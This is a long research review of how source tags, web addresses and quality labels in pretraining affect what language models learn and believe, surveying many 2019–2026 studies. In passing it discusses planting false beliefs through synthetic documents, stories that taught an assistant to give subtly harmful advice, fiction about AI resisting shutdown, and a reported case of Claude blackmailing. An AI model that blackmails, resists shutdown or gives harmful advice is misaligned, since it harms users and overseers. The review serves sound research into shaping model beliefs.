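Models trained on thousands of documents about one subject tend to bring it up where it doesn't belong. One of the false claims was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and won unanimous approval. A model trained on this claim might praise Relyvrio when a user asked how regulators assess drugs for rare diseases, or even asked for advice on a career in health policy.

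The DOCTAG prefix was meant to stop these stray mentions. The model sees the prefix but is not trained to produce it, just as Gao and colleagues left web addresses out of the loss. It learns to write about Relyvrio after the prefix, which users' questions never contain. Mixing in web pages reduced stray mentions, and adding the prefix reduced them further. The models still raised the subject somewhat more than the original model did, but they could almost never say which false claim they had been trained on. They believed the claim about as strongly as before.

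In this experiment, then, a tag did control when a claim surfaced without controlling whether the model believed it. The training objective suggests why. The chance that a document contains the claim is a product of two things:

P(claim | prefix) = P(subject comes up | prefix) × P(claim | subject comes up, prefix)

Suppose that nine in ten documents with the prefix discuss baking temperatures, compared with one in 10,000 ordinary web pages. A model that uses the prefix to predict the subject will then predict both kinds of text better. The prefix is much less useful for predicting the temperature, because every document with the prefix gives 450°F and hardly any of the web pages mention a temperature. Training therefore barely penalises the model for predicting 450°F whether or not the prefix is present.

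If the 40,000 web pages had been recipes that gave 350°F, the prefix would also have predicted the temperature. The model could then have lowered its loss by predicting the false figure only in text with the prefix. Slocum and colleagues did not run this version, but it would take few resources and would be a useful test of what a tag needs to limit belief.

If a developer tags every AI thriller and the model stops bringing up murderous computers, that is not evidence that it has stopped expecting AI systems to behave like them. The developer would have to ask the model about AI systems directly and watch how it acts in situations like those in the stories. DOCTAG is also a meaningless string, so we can't infer from its failure to limit belief how a model would treat a tag whose meaning it has already learned, such as "short story".

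### Why would random tags matter more than famous names?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model absorbed more from text marked with a random tag if earlier text with that tag had been reliable than if it had been unreliable. Slocum and colleagues found that documents attributed to Stanford were as persuasive as documents attributed to no particular source. There are several ways to reconcile the two results.

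The training stage is probably not the explanation, because both main experiments finetuned pretrained models. For the same reason, neither shows how much a famous name would affect what a model learns during pretraining.

Conflict between sources explains only part of the difference between these results. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, nothing in the new data competed with the claims. The new definitions in the tag experiment had no competing definitions either, yet the tags still made a difference. However, the tags had built a track record earlier in the experiment, whereas any reputation the famous names had must have come from pretraining.

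That reputation may be a weaker signal than it looks. The random tags reliably separated good definitions from bad ones, but a famous university's name appears in advertisements for supplements and articles that misreport its research as well as in its own papers, so a mention of Stanford is not much evidence that a page is accurate. The publisher's identity would be better evidence, but the rewriting changed the people and institutions mentioned inside the documents, not the publisher.

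The comparison also lacked a bad source. In the two-stage tag experiment, a bad record reduced what the model learned, but a good record was no better than none. If ordinary documents work the same way, those with a famous name, an invented name or no name should teach the model about equally well, which is what Slocum and colleagues found. A version of their documents attributed to a known parody site or a discredited institute would have been more informative.

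Finally, 40,000 documents may be too many to detect a discount for weak sources. The tag effect was small, and a slight discount could disappear once a model has trained on the same claim tens of thousands of times. The best range to test is around 2,000 to 10,000 documents, where belief is still forming.

The lack of a bad source and the large number of documents seem to me the most likely explanations, and one experiment could test both. Researchers could invent two institutes, one with a good record and one with a bad record, then have each publish a new claim in 500, 2,000 or 10,000 documents.

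### Source cues in a prompt

Models are far more sensitive to sources when the source and the claim are both in the prompt. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them how others had answered, for example that nine domain experts had all said "no". The models included Llama 3.3 70B, the one that Slocum and colleagues finetuned. The reported answers were right only half the time, so they carried no useful information. These are the rates at which the models gave the wrong answer when the whole group had given it:

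| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other language models | Errors with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 37% | 16% | 10–12% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39% | 16% | 4–11% |
| Moral judgement | 64% | 39% | 13–38% |

The last column gives the range across the four models. It shows that some of the agreement would have happened anyway, and that other language models had only a modest influence on the factual questions. Nine friends had about as much influence as nine language models.

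When one human and one language model disagreed, the models seldom changed their original answer. When they did, they moved towards a human expert's answer 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question, but towards a friend's answer only 28% to 40% of the time.

Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how much wrong advice shifted Llama 3.3 70B's odds on the reading questions. Wrong advice from nine experts typically multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 2,900, compared with about 40 for nine language models and 10 for nine friends. The word "experts" in a question therefore affected the model very strongly, even though famous names in its training documents had made no difference.

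Information presented as hearsay changes a model's estimates less than the same information stated as fact. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely a statement was, gave them one more piece of information and asked again. For instance, learning that a water-splashing festival is on nearby should make a model less sure that wet ground means rain. Jhang introduced the same information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and tested 15 combinations of a model and a way of running it. Information stated as fact moved the average probability 16 to 29 points in the right direction. Hearsay moved it 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of the 15 combinations.

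The three configurations that Jhang tested first also moved in the wrong direction more often:

| Model | Movement when stated as fact | Reduction for hearsay | Wrong direction, fact | Wrong direction, hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 points | 2.0 points | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 20.0 points | 4.8 points | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 points | 5.4 points | 9.2% | 11.7% |

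A reader who only trusted hearsay less would shift less, but in the same direction. The extra reversals suggest that the wording has a less consistent effect. Researchers also have no agreed figure for how much a model should discount an anonymous report, so the study can't establish whether these reductions are too small.

Repetition can outweigh a source cue even within a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 open-weight models preferred information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's information reversed this preference. This fits the suspicion that famous names could make little difference across 40,000 documents.

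A source's credibility affects a model's answers more in a prompt than in training because the model can combine the source and the claim while it works out the answer. After training, it has to answer a question that mentions no source, so the source can help only if it affected how the model stored the claim or if the model can recall the source. Bajaj and Tiganj add that post-training may reward models for deferring to whatever context a user supplies. If so, some of the apparent deference to experts is deference to the prompt, and we shouldn't expect it to carry over to how a model learns from documents.

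### Characters from elite universities

*Story Imprinting*, a study from September 2026, found that finetuned assistants pick up more from characters who resemble them, which can look like evidence that prestige matters in training. In one experiment, researchers finetuned an assistant on short stories about people. In half the stories, a helpful character began talking about bees when told not to do something. In the other half, a dismissive character talked about crows instead. Afterwards, when a user told the assistant not to do something, it talked about bees about 50% of the time and crows about 10%. The researchers call this the affinity effect.

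The researchers then made all the characters helpful and varied only their universities. The stories mentioned a sweatshirt, mug or diploma from either an elite university such as Yale or a less prestigious one such as Middle Tennessee State. The university's name was filled in last, so the two groups of characters were otherwise alike. When someone was confused, one group compared things to otters and the other to octopuses, and the researchers swapped the animals to check that neither habit was easier to learn. The finetuned GPT-4.1 adopted the elite group's habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other group's in 21.7%.

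A further experiment used moral beliefs. Some characters argued for protecting future generations and others for helping people alive today.

| Training stories | Open answers favouring the future | Choice of a future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

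The model moved towards the elite characters' view on both measures, though unevenly. Most of the change in its choice of charity came simply from training on the stories.

The researchers doubt that this apparent deference to a credible source is real, because Slocum and colleagues found that changing the credibility of the people in their documents had little effect. They think it more likely that the model represents its assistant as someone similar to a graduate of an elite university, perhaps because both know a lot about technical subjects. They note that ChatGPT often answers "MIT" when a user asks where it would have studied.

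The otter result supports their view, since a habit of mentioning otters isn't a claim that could be credible. The bees experiment also supports it. When the researchers prompted the assistant to be dismissive, it switched to mentioning crows, as the dismissive character did. The prompt changed how closely the characters resembled the assistant, but not how credible they were.

The evidence from Slocum and colleagues is weaker support than it appears, because their documents all made the same claim. *Story Imprinting* used two groups with opposing views, so a slight preference for one source could matter much more there, as the researchers partly concede. Deference could therefore still explain the moral beliefs. Prompting the trained model to play a graduate of Middle Tennessee State would help test this. The model should move towards the less prestigious group's views if resemblance is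 responsible, but keep the elite group's views if deference is.

The traits spread from the stories to ordinary conversations even when the text was clearly marked as fiction. In most of the experiments, each training example began with a user asking for a story. In one dataset, 100 of 6,000 stories had a helper who gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained assistant gave such advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. But when the researchers mixed stories into data more like a pretraining corpus, the contest between rival characters produced much weaker transfer, so the effect may be smaller in a real training run.

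### The same sentences in four frames

A more direct way to study framing is to keep the sentences the same and change what surrounds them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with beliefs about the self in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They wrote 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, in the voice of someone who feels incapable. They wrote similar sets for someone who feels worthless, unlovable, worthy, lovable or capable. After training a model on one set, they gave it a questionnaire about other matters, such as how it would cope with a problem or explain an event, and measured how much more often it chose answers that expressed the trained belief.

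They presented the reactions as the model's own replies in a conversation, as the thoughts of a person called Sam, as entries in the model's own thought record, or as examples on a therapy worksheet. The table shows the increase in matching answers, in percentage points:

| Model | Own replies | Sam's thoughts | Own thought record | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 | 16.5 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
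| Qwen3 8B | 19.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.9 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 11.6 |

The frame clearly affected how much the models absorbed, and the frames ranked in the same order in all three models. Even the worksheet kept 51% to 61% of the effect. The models had learned to predict the sentences about equally well in every frame. Qwen3 8B learned to predict the worksheet's sentences best but absorbed the least from them. As with the random tags, the loss did not indicate how much a model would absorb.

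It is less clear which feature of the frames mattered. They differ in layout as well as in whose thoughts they present. The thought record was in the first person but had less effect than Sam's thoughts, so grammatical person can't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues attribute it to whether the model produced the reactions as its own replies. A pretraining document is never the model's own reply, so the weaker frames are the better comparison for labelled web text.

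Models trained on thoughts attributed to Sam changed their judgements about Sam only slightly more than their judgements about themselves. They also changed their judgements about Jordan, a person who never appeared in training, by a similar amount.

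## What happens when every document carries its source address or a quality score?

Slocum and colleagues put one meaningless prefix on 40,000 documents about a single claim. Metadata conditioning goes much further by starting nearly every pretraining document with a description, usually its web address, so the model can learn from billions of tokens what kind of text follows each description. Most researchers who use the method want to train a good model on less data, and they judge it by scores on standard tests, which do not measure whether the model gives less weight to claims from poor sources.

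### The training objective

Ordinary training minimises this loss on a document, where xₜ is the token at position t:

loss = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

With metadata c in front of the document, the loss becomes:

loss = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The sum still covers only the document's own tokens. In early trials, Gao and colleagues found that also training on the address tokens slightly lowered the model's test scores. That makes sense, because the address comes first, so the model has nothing to predict it from and could learn little more than how common each site is. Leaving these tokens out of the sum also makes the loss comparable with that of ordinary training.

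Developers of large models have begun to use the method. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model that uses 11 billion parameters at a time. Each of its pretraining examples began with a readable string giving the content type (such as book, paper or web), language, domain and source. The developers counted the loss on this string at first but later stopped counting it, reasoning that the model had by then learned to use the metadata.

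### Control codes

Marking training text with its source goes back at least to *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which describes a model of 1.63 billion parameters trained at Salesforce. Each passage in the training data began with a "control code" naming its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or one of 45 Reddit forums. When prompted with "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider if given the code for a horror forum, and about a satisfied customer if given the code for reviews.

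Some of the codes were full web addresses, and the model learned to use the information in them. The team invented three CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister, identical except for the year. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

The same model can also work backwards from a text to its likely source, by Bayes' rule:

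P(source | text) ∝ P(text | source) × P(source)

Keskar and colleagues treated all sources as equally likely beforehand, so the ranking depended only on how well each code predicted the text. For "Global warming is a lie.", the top three sources were Reddit's forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracies and science. When the team removed the full stop, a forum for simple explanations moved to the top. They warn that the ranking does not measure truth. Competing claims tend to appear in the same places, and a science forum contains many false claims that its members quote to reject.

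### Storing facts amid junk

The early result closest to a credibility effect comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), which measured how many facts a model can store. It used short biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The researchers chose these details at random, except that the employer determined the place of work. Because the facts were random, they could calculate how many bits of information a model must have stored to predict the facts as well as it did.

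A model that saw each fact in a set of biographies 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed these useful biographies with junk, which made up seven eighths of the training tokens. The junk was the same kind of biography, for 100 million other people. With so many, the model saw each one less than once on average, too seldom to learn anything about them.

| Junk in the training data | Special token on useful text | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful facts stored, compared with no junk |
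|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100 | 100% |
| 100 million people | No | 100 | 5% |
| 100 million people | No | 300 | 33% |
| 100 million people | No | 1,000 | 77% |
| 100 million people | Yes | 100 | 50% |
| 100 million people | Yes | 300 | 100% |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | No | 100 | 100% |

At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters would store about 100 million bits without junk data, 5 million with it, and 50 million with junk when a special token marks the useful biographies. The model received no explanation of what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to the domain name "wikipedia.org" and conclude that a model given domain names can identify which sites are rich in knowledge and prioritize learning from them.

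The paper recommends the method for "high-credibility data", but the experiment varied how often facts recurred, not how credible they were. The junk biographies were as well written as the useful ones and contradicted nothing, and they counted as junk only because each appeared too rarely to be worth memorising. The token probably helped the model avoid using capacity on details that rarely recurred. This standard would rank a site that repeats one conspiracy theory on every page above a site that publishes a different careful measurement on each page.

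### Addresses for the first 90% of training

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on ordinary web text. Their method, called MeCo, puts the site's domain name in front of every document for the first 90% of training and leaves it off for the last 10%, the "cooldown". They trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and averaged its scores on ten tests, most of them about science, common sense or general knowledge. It scored 56.7%, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so MeCo used 33% less data.

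The cooldown matters because users' questions don't come with addresses. A model trained with addresses throughout scored only 50.3% on test questions without them. Mixing documents with and without addresses throughout training, in the same proportions, worked nearly as well as the cooldown, scoring 56.4%.

One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, bears on credibility, since it measures whether a model repeats common human misconceptions. A model that had learned to discount poor sources ought to do better on it. The results, in per cent, depend on the size of the model:

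| Model size | Ten-test average, ordinary | Ten-test average, MeCo | TruthfulQA, ordinary | TruthfulQA, MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 51.5 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 |

The average rose at every size, but the TruthfulQA score rose only at 1.6 billion parameters. At that size, the TruthfulQA score also rose when models were trained on two other web corpora, by 7.5 and 2.2 points. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once. To estimate the effect of chance, they repeated the last tenth of one ordinary run on different data. This moved the ten-test average by about 0.1 points, but it doesn't capture variation from the first nine tenths. The gain in average score is therefore fairly convincing, but the results don't consistently show that addresses made the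 models less prone to misconceptions.

### Putting an address in front of a question

A model trained this way still responds to addresses after the cooldown. Gao and colleagues put two real ones in front of test questions: an anonymous message board known for offensive content, and a trivia site. The questions came without worked examples, and the scores are percentages:

| Address in front of the question | Easy science | Hard science | Common sense | Elementary science facts |
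|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The model had learned something about how people write on each site. But the trivia site differs from the message board in format as well as accuracy, and a page of quiz questions is a natural place to find a quiz answer. A better comparison would use two quiz sites, one of which has many wrong answers.

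Invented addresses also raised the MeCo model's average, from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the ordinary model's average barely changed. The team made up one address for each test, such as "www.factquizmaster.com", without trying alternatives. In the paper's introduction, the team attributes a six-point gain on the common-sense test to an invented address, but the results table shows that gain for the real trivia site. The well-supported effect of invented addresses is therefore about half a point.

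The team also had the models write 4,096 short texts from scratch and scored them with a toxic-language detector. Starting from Wikipedia's address made both models' texts less toxic. The effect was stronger for the MeCo model, whose texts were several times less toxic than those from an ordinary model with no address. Wikipedia's articles are rarely abusive, so a good imitation would be polite whether or not it was accurate.

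In all these tests the model predicts what a given site would publish. Its lower scores with the message board's address suggest that it predicts worse answers for that site. We can't infer from them whether it learned less from that board during training, because it must have learned the board's errors to imitate them.

### Why random strings work too

Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, so pages from the same site still shared a label, but the label had no meaning. The average score was again 56.7%. Two- or three-word topic descriptions written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%. Using only the last part of the domain name, such as "org", gave 56.2%. The benefit therefore seems to come from sorting documents into fairly small groups, and it doesn't matter much whether the label has a meaning or whether the groups are sites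 or topics.

The results with random strings don't show whether the model judges sources or only groups them. The random tags in the experiments of Krasheninnikov and colleagues also meant nothing at first, but the model learned which ones marked reliable text, and it could learn the same about a site's random string. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model learns to favour useful groups or only organises the corpus better, without learning which groups are good. The results with topic labels slightly favour the second explanation, since a topic covers many sites and has no single record of accuracy.

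Small sites are a problem for any explanation based on reputation. The most common 2% of addresses, each with more than about 100 documents, supplied 65% of the text. The rest came from sites with fewer documents, which give a model little evidence of how reliable they are. Yet labelling only the common sites and marking the rest "unknown" lost part of the benefit, so rare addresses help too.

For large sites, an address gives a strong clue to genre. The fan fiction site fanfiction.net supplied 0.148% of the documents, more than half of Wikipedia's 0.256%. A model trained with addresses would have many chances to learn that text from that site is fiction.

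### Which kinds of metadata help?

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared three kinds of metadata: full web addresses, quality scores, and labels that combined one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, adding metadata to a random 90% of the text. Only the addresses helped. A model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score on nine tests that a model trained without metadata reached with 100 billion.

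The score rose only when each question followed five worked examples, from 46.7% to 47.8%. Without examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Gao and colleagues also used five examples in their main comparison. But Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the MeCo result. In their setup, a model with a cooldown did no better than an ordinary one. They suggest that differences in the data, the models or the testing software may explain this. The failure is a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure for the amount of data saved.

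The quality scores are limited evidence about credibility labels, for two reasons. First, they come from a program trained on another model's ratings, from 0 to 5, of how educational a page is, and a page can teach clearly and still be wrong. Second, the corpus, FineWeb-Edu, contains only pages that scored about 3 or more, so the label had three values, all of them fairly good, and the model was never trained on a page marked as poor.

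In a follow-up, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, tried finer labels. They gave quality as a two-digit number between 25 and 50, and had a language model describe each document's topic and format in its own words. They also tried putting the metadata after the text. The table shows average test scores, in per cent, which compare with 46.7 for ordinary training:

| Metadata | Before the text | After the text |
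|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 fixed combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five meaningless tokens, the same every time | 47.1 | Not tested |

Finer labels helped, although coarse ones had not. With two-digit quality scores, the model reached the ordinary model's final level after 60 billion tokens, saving about as much data as with addresses. Using both gave no lasting benefit over using one, which suggests that they supply overlapping information.

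When the metadata comes after the text, the model cannot use it to predict the document, so here training does include the loss on the metadata. The model therefore learns to predict a page's quality or topic from its text. The best of these labels reduced the training data needed by about 20%. Coarse quality scores helped more than precise ones. Further tests suggested that the model trained on precise scores became good at judging quality at the expense of other abilities.

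Putting the score after the text comes closest of all the variants to teaching a model to assess what it reads, because the model has to predict the score from the text alone. If the scores rated accuracy instead of educational value, the model might learn to notice signs of an unreliable page even without a label. Nobody has tested whether it would then absorb less from such pages. It might not, since Slocum and colleagues found that a model can recognise a false claim when asked and still use it.

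The last row of the table is a reason to interpret the others cautiously, because five tokens that carried no information about the document produced 40% of the gain that addresses did. The empty markers that enclose the metadata produced no gain by themselves. The model attended to the five tokens differently in good and poor text, so it may have used them to build up its own estimate of the document's quality.

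Part of the address's benefit also has little to do with the source. The end of an address often summarises the page, as in "star-spotted" or "george-clooney-interview", so the model can copy words from it. When the team used only the domain name, which identifies the site, the score rose to 47.2%, half of the full gain.

### A label can change the facts

Labels that didn't speed up training still proved useful for controlling what a model writes. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi exaggerated a label's effect by comparing the model's scores for each possible next token with and without the label:

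adjusted score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary effect of the label, and higher values amplify it. If a token scores 2 without the label and 3 with it, its adjusted score at γ = 4 is 2 + 4 × (3 − 2) = 6.

The team asked the model to complete "Julius Caesar was assassinated because", with a label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty. At γ = 1, the model produced a sensible reason and then moved on to Roman clothing. At γ = 2, the reason it gave was "his taste in makeup", and at γ = 4 it was that "he wore too much jewelry". The label was meant to set the subject and style, but it also changed the claims.

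A quality label was less dependable. GPT-4o graded completions of 50 history prompts from 1 to 10, partly for correctness. When the team amplified the label "Quality Score: 5", the model trained with quality scores improved from 5.4 to 6.5, while an ordinary model trained without them improved from 5.5 to 7.0. The ordinary model presumably understood the words "quality score" from ordinary text.

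### Hidden properties and short prompts

In their first study, Fan and colleagues found a gain with five worked examples but none without them. This fits an earlier finding by Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, that labels in training can make a model worse at working out what kind of text it is reading.

The study used artificial texts from context-free grammars, which build a text by repeatedly replacing symbols with strings of other symbols. For example, a grammar might turn S into "A B", then A into "0 0" and B into "1 0 1", which gives the text 00101. The study's grammars had five levels, with two alternative sets of rules at each. For each text, a random choice at every level determined the grammar, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. These choices stand in for hidden properties such as source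 or style, which affect a text's words without being stated in it.

The researchers trained small models from scratch with labels that revealed the choices at none, one, three or all five levels. Half of the training texts carried the labels and the rest had blanks. They then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled text and checked whether it could finish it grammatically. These are the success rates:

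| Levels revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The models that had seen detailed labels failed almost completely when given a five-token prompt. With longer prompts, those that had seen one or three levels did slightly better than the model without labels. Revealing all five levels hurt performance on short prompts and didn't clearly improve it on long ones.

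Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts, as in the earlier formula for a predictor unsure of a text's source. The model has to infer the hidden choices from the prompt and then predict the continuation given those choices.

Suppose there are two equally common grammars, and the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.9 under grammar A and 0.1 under grammar B. If a short prompt makes A 80% likely, the right prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A model that cannot tell which grammar the prompt comes from predicts 0.5. Labeling the grammar during training makes it easier for the model to learn to use it, but the model no longer has to learn to infer the grammar from the text. When the labels are removed, not having learned this hurts predictions most on short prompts, which contain few clues.

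The team checked this by training classifiers to read the hidden choices from the models' internal activity. With five tokens of text, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with three or five levels of labels. The gap had largely closed after 50 to 100 tokens.

This account is hard to reconcile with the models' next-token loss on unlabelled text, which was almost the same even early on. At position 5, it was 0.8867 for the model without labels and 0.8866 for the one with all five. A model that had lost the ability to infer the grammar should have predicted those tokens worse. The researchers say that the model's losses and gains in the two parts of the prediction offset each other, but this doesn't explain why they would cancel so exactly at each position. The reason for the drop in grammatical accuracy is therefore less certain than the drop itself.

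These were small models trained on artificial strings, with blanks mixed in throughout training instead of a cooldown. If the effect also occurs in large models, it would be a problem for credibility labels. A prompt like "Would an AI resist being shut down?" is short and gives no sign of its source, and a model that has learned to get the genre from a label might be worse at telling whether the prompt belongs to an interview or a thriller.

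### When the question has no address

None of these tests measures whether a model believes a poor source less once the address is gone. The training objective gives little reason to expect that it would. Suppose 100 documents discuss whether AI systems resist shutdown, and only their addresses tell them apart. Eighty come from a fiction site and describe resistance, and 20 come from a laboratory and describe compliance. A model given the laboratory's address should predict compliance. Without an address, the prediction with the lowest loss is a mixture:

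P(resists) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

Addresses let a model distinguish the two sources, but when they are missing, the objective rewards it for weighting each source by how much text it supplied. The best prediction would be the same for a model that never saw an address. If labelled training did reduce belief in the fiction site, that would have to come from how the model generalises or uses its limited capacity, as in the experiments of Krasheninnikov and colleagues and of Allen-Zhu and Li.

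To test this directly, researchers could pretrain a model on documents with addresses, including some from sites that other text often confirms and some from sites that it often contradicts. Each site would also make a few new claims that appear nowhere else and are left out of the cooldown. After the cooldown, the researchers would ask the model about those claims without giving an address. Comparing it with a second model trained on the same documents without addresses would show how much of any difference was due to the addresses. The choice of text for the cooldown may also matter, since late training data strongly affected the models of Tice and colleagues.

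A developer could instead supply a trustworthy address with every question. Some evidence suggests that this kind of conditioning helps when the right answer depends on the source. Mukherjee and colleagues studied news questions whose answers vary by country, and found that including the source during pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond supplying it with the question. They suggest that publication dates could similarly help with a question like "Who is the president?" The correct answers to these questions vary by country or date, whereas a model should reject a false claim about AI wherever it appeared.

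A fixed address at the top of a conversation could also lose its influence as the text below it grows. *Steerable by Design* (2026) points out that when a model has to infer the source from the text, its belief about the source "belongs to whoever writes the context". A few sentences in the style of Reddit can make the model write that way too. A prompt that reads like the opening of a thriller could likewise make it write a thriller, which is how Kutasov and colleagues explain Claude's blackmail.

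The study's solution is to feed the description into the model through a separate channel that cannot be changed through the text. Its labels are features extracted from another network's internal activity, so they are much more specific than site names. When nobody sets the channel, however, the model fills it with a guess based on the text, which gives the writer of the prompt some influence again. The channel would protect a model from a misleading prompt only if the developer fixed the channel's setting in advance. Other researchers have tried labels for value or safety instead of source, which raises the question of whether a label changes the model's behaviour.

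### Models that name their sources

A model could also report where it learned something. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, developed a way to teach this with almost no change to the model or the usual training process:

1. They give every pretraining document a unique identifier and include it in the training text, so the model can associate the identifier with the document's contents.
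2. They then train the model on example questions, with answers that include the identifier of the supporting document. These examples cover only some of the documents.
3. They test the model on questions about the other documents, whose identifiers it saw only in pretraining.

The last step matters because a developer could not write example questions for billions of web pages. The model has to learn the general skill of recalling a source and apply it to documents the examples didn't cover.

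Because the model produces the identifier itself, the identifier can in principle point to a source that shares no wording with the answer. A search tool such as OLMoTrace instead looks for matching text after the model has answered. The model's identifier can also be wrong, and even a correct one shows only that the document supports the answer, which the model may have learned from other documents.

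Identifiers would be most useful for claims with few sources. The belief that AI systems want to survive might come from thousands of novels, essays and forum posts, which no single identifier would represent. For a belief like this, it would be better to train the model to name the kind of source, such as fiction or a laboratory report.

Even then, a source that the model states after its answer cannot affect that answer, although a reader can still discount a claim that the model attributes to a novel. The model itself could discount the claim only if it recalled the source before answering and its training had rewarded it for taking the source's reliability into account.

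## How could documents about AI be sorted, and who would decide?

A label such as "fiction" or "laboratory report" is useful only if it is applied to the right pages. A web corpus has billions of pages, so people can label only a small sample, and programs have to label the rest. Developers already use such programs to choose training data and could reuse them to label writing about AI.

### Address lists and keywords

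The method that takes the least work is to look up a page's site on a list. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) merges two public lists into a single list of 2,672 domains, each marked as fake, unreliable, mixed, conspiracy or satire. It also gives each domain a credibility score between 0 and 1, using signals such as its age, its popularity and how often fact-checkers have dealt with it.

Lists like this cover few sites. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used expert ratings of 11,520 news sites, but its web data for a single month covered about 50 million sites. The rated sites are presumably among the most widely read, so their share of the text is larger than their share of sites. Such lists still can't cover the many small sites. In a corpus of 200 billion tokens, *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted about 18,500 sites with more than a thousand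 pages each and 14.7 million smaller ones.

Kondrup and colleagues trained models to predict a site's credibility from its text, its links and how both change over time. In classifying sites simply as credible or not, the models were 85% accurate, compared with 56% for existing methods. However, most of the 662,575 labeled sites came from collections built to detect phishing, so the 85% mainly reflects success at spotting scams rather than at telling careful journalism from careless journalism.

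A site rating also applies equally to everything on the site, even though a newspaper may publish a science report, a columnist's guess and a short story about robots.

Keyword searches can find documents on a subject across all sites, as the blocklist of Tice and colleagues did for AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, gathered 371,312 newspaper articles with search terms that included "chatbot", "bot" and "big data". Such a search can collect writing about AI for another tool to sort, but it cannot separate a novel from a research paper that uses the same words.

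### Classifiers for topic, format and quality

Wettig and colleagues sort pages into 24 topics, such as health or politics, and 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial. They defined each category and used Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, to classify 100,000 pages by those definitions. They then trained a 140-million-parameter model to reproduce its labels, since running the large model on a whole corpus would take too much computing power.

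The small model matched the large one on 93.5% of pages for topic and 91.8% for format. In the worst categories, the figures were 87.1% for topic and 80.5% for format. All these figures count only pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident, which leaves out 21% of pages for format. They also measure agreement with the large model rather than with people. When the small model was given only the text of a page, without its address, agreement on format fell to 88.9%.

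A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still make many errors in a rare category. Suppose 2% of a million pages about AI are fiction, and a classifier catches 90% of the fiction but wrongly marks 2% of the other pages as fiction. It will correctly label 18,000 pages as fiction and wrongly label 19,600 as fiction. Its overall accuracy is about 98%, yet more than half of its "fiction" labels are wrong.

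Quality classifiers give each page a single score, and they favour some formats over others. The table shows what percentage of a corpus each of four formats made up before and after Wettig and colleagues applied two common filters. One filter, FineWeb-Edu, favours educational pages, and the other, DCLM-fasttext, favours pages that resemble chatbot conversations.

| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
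|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
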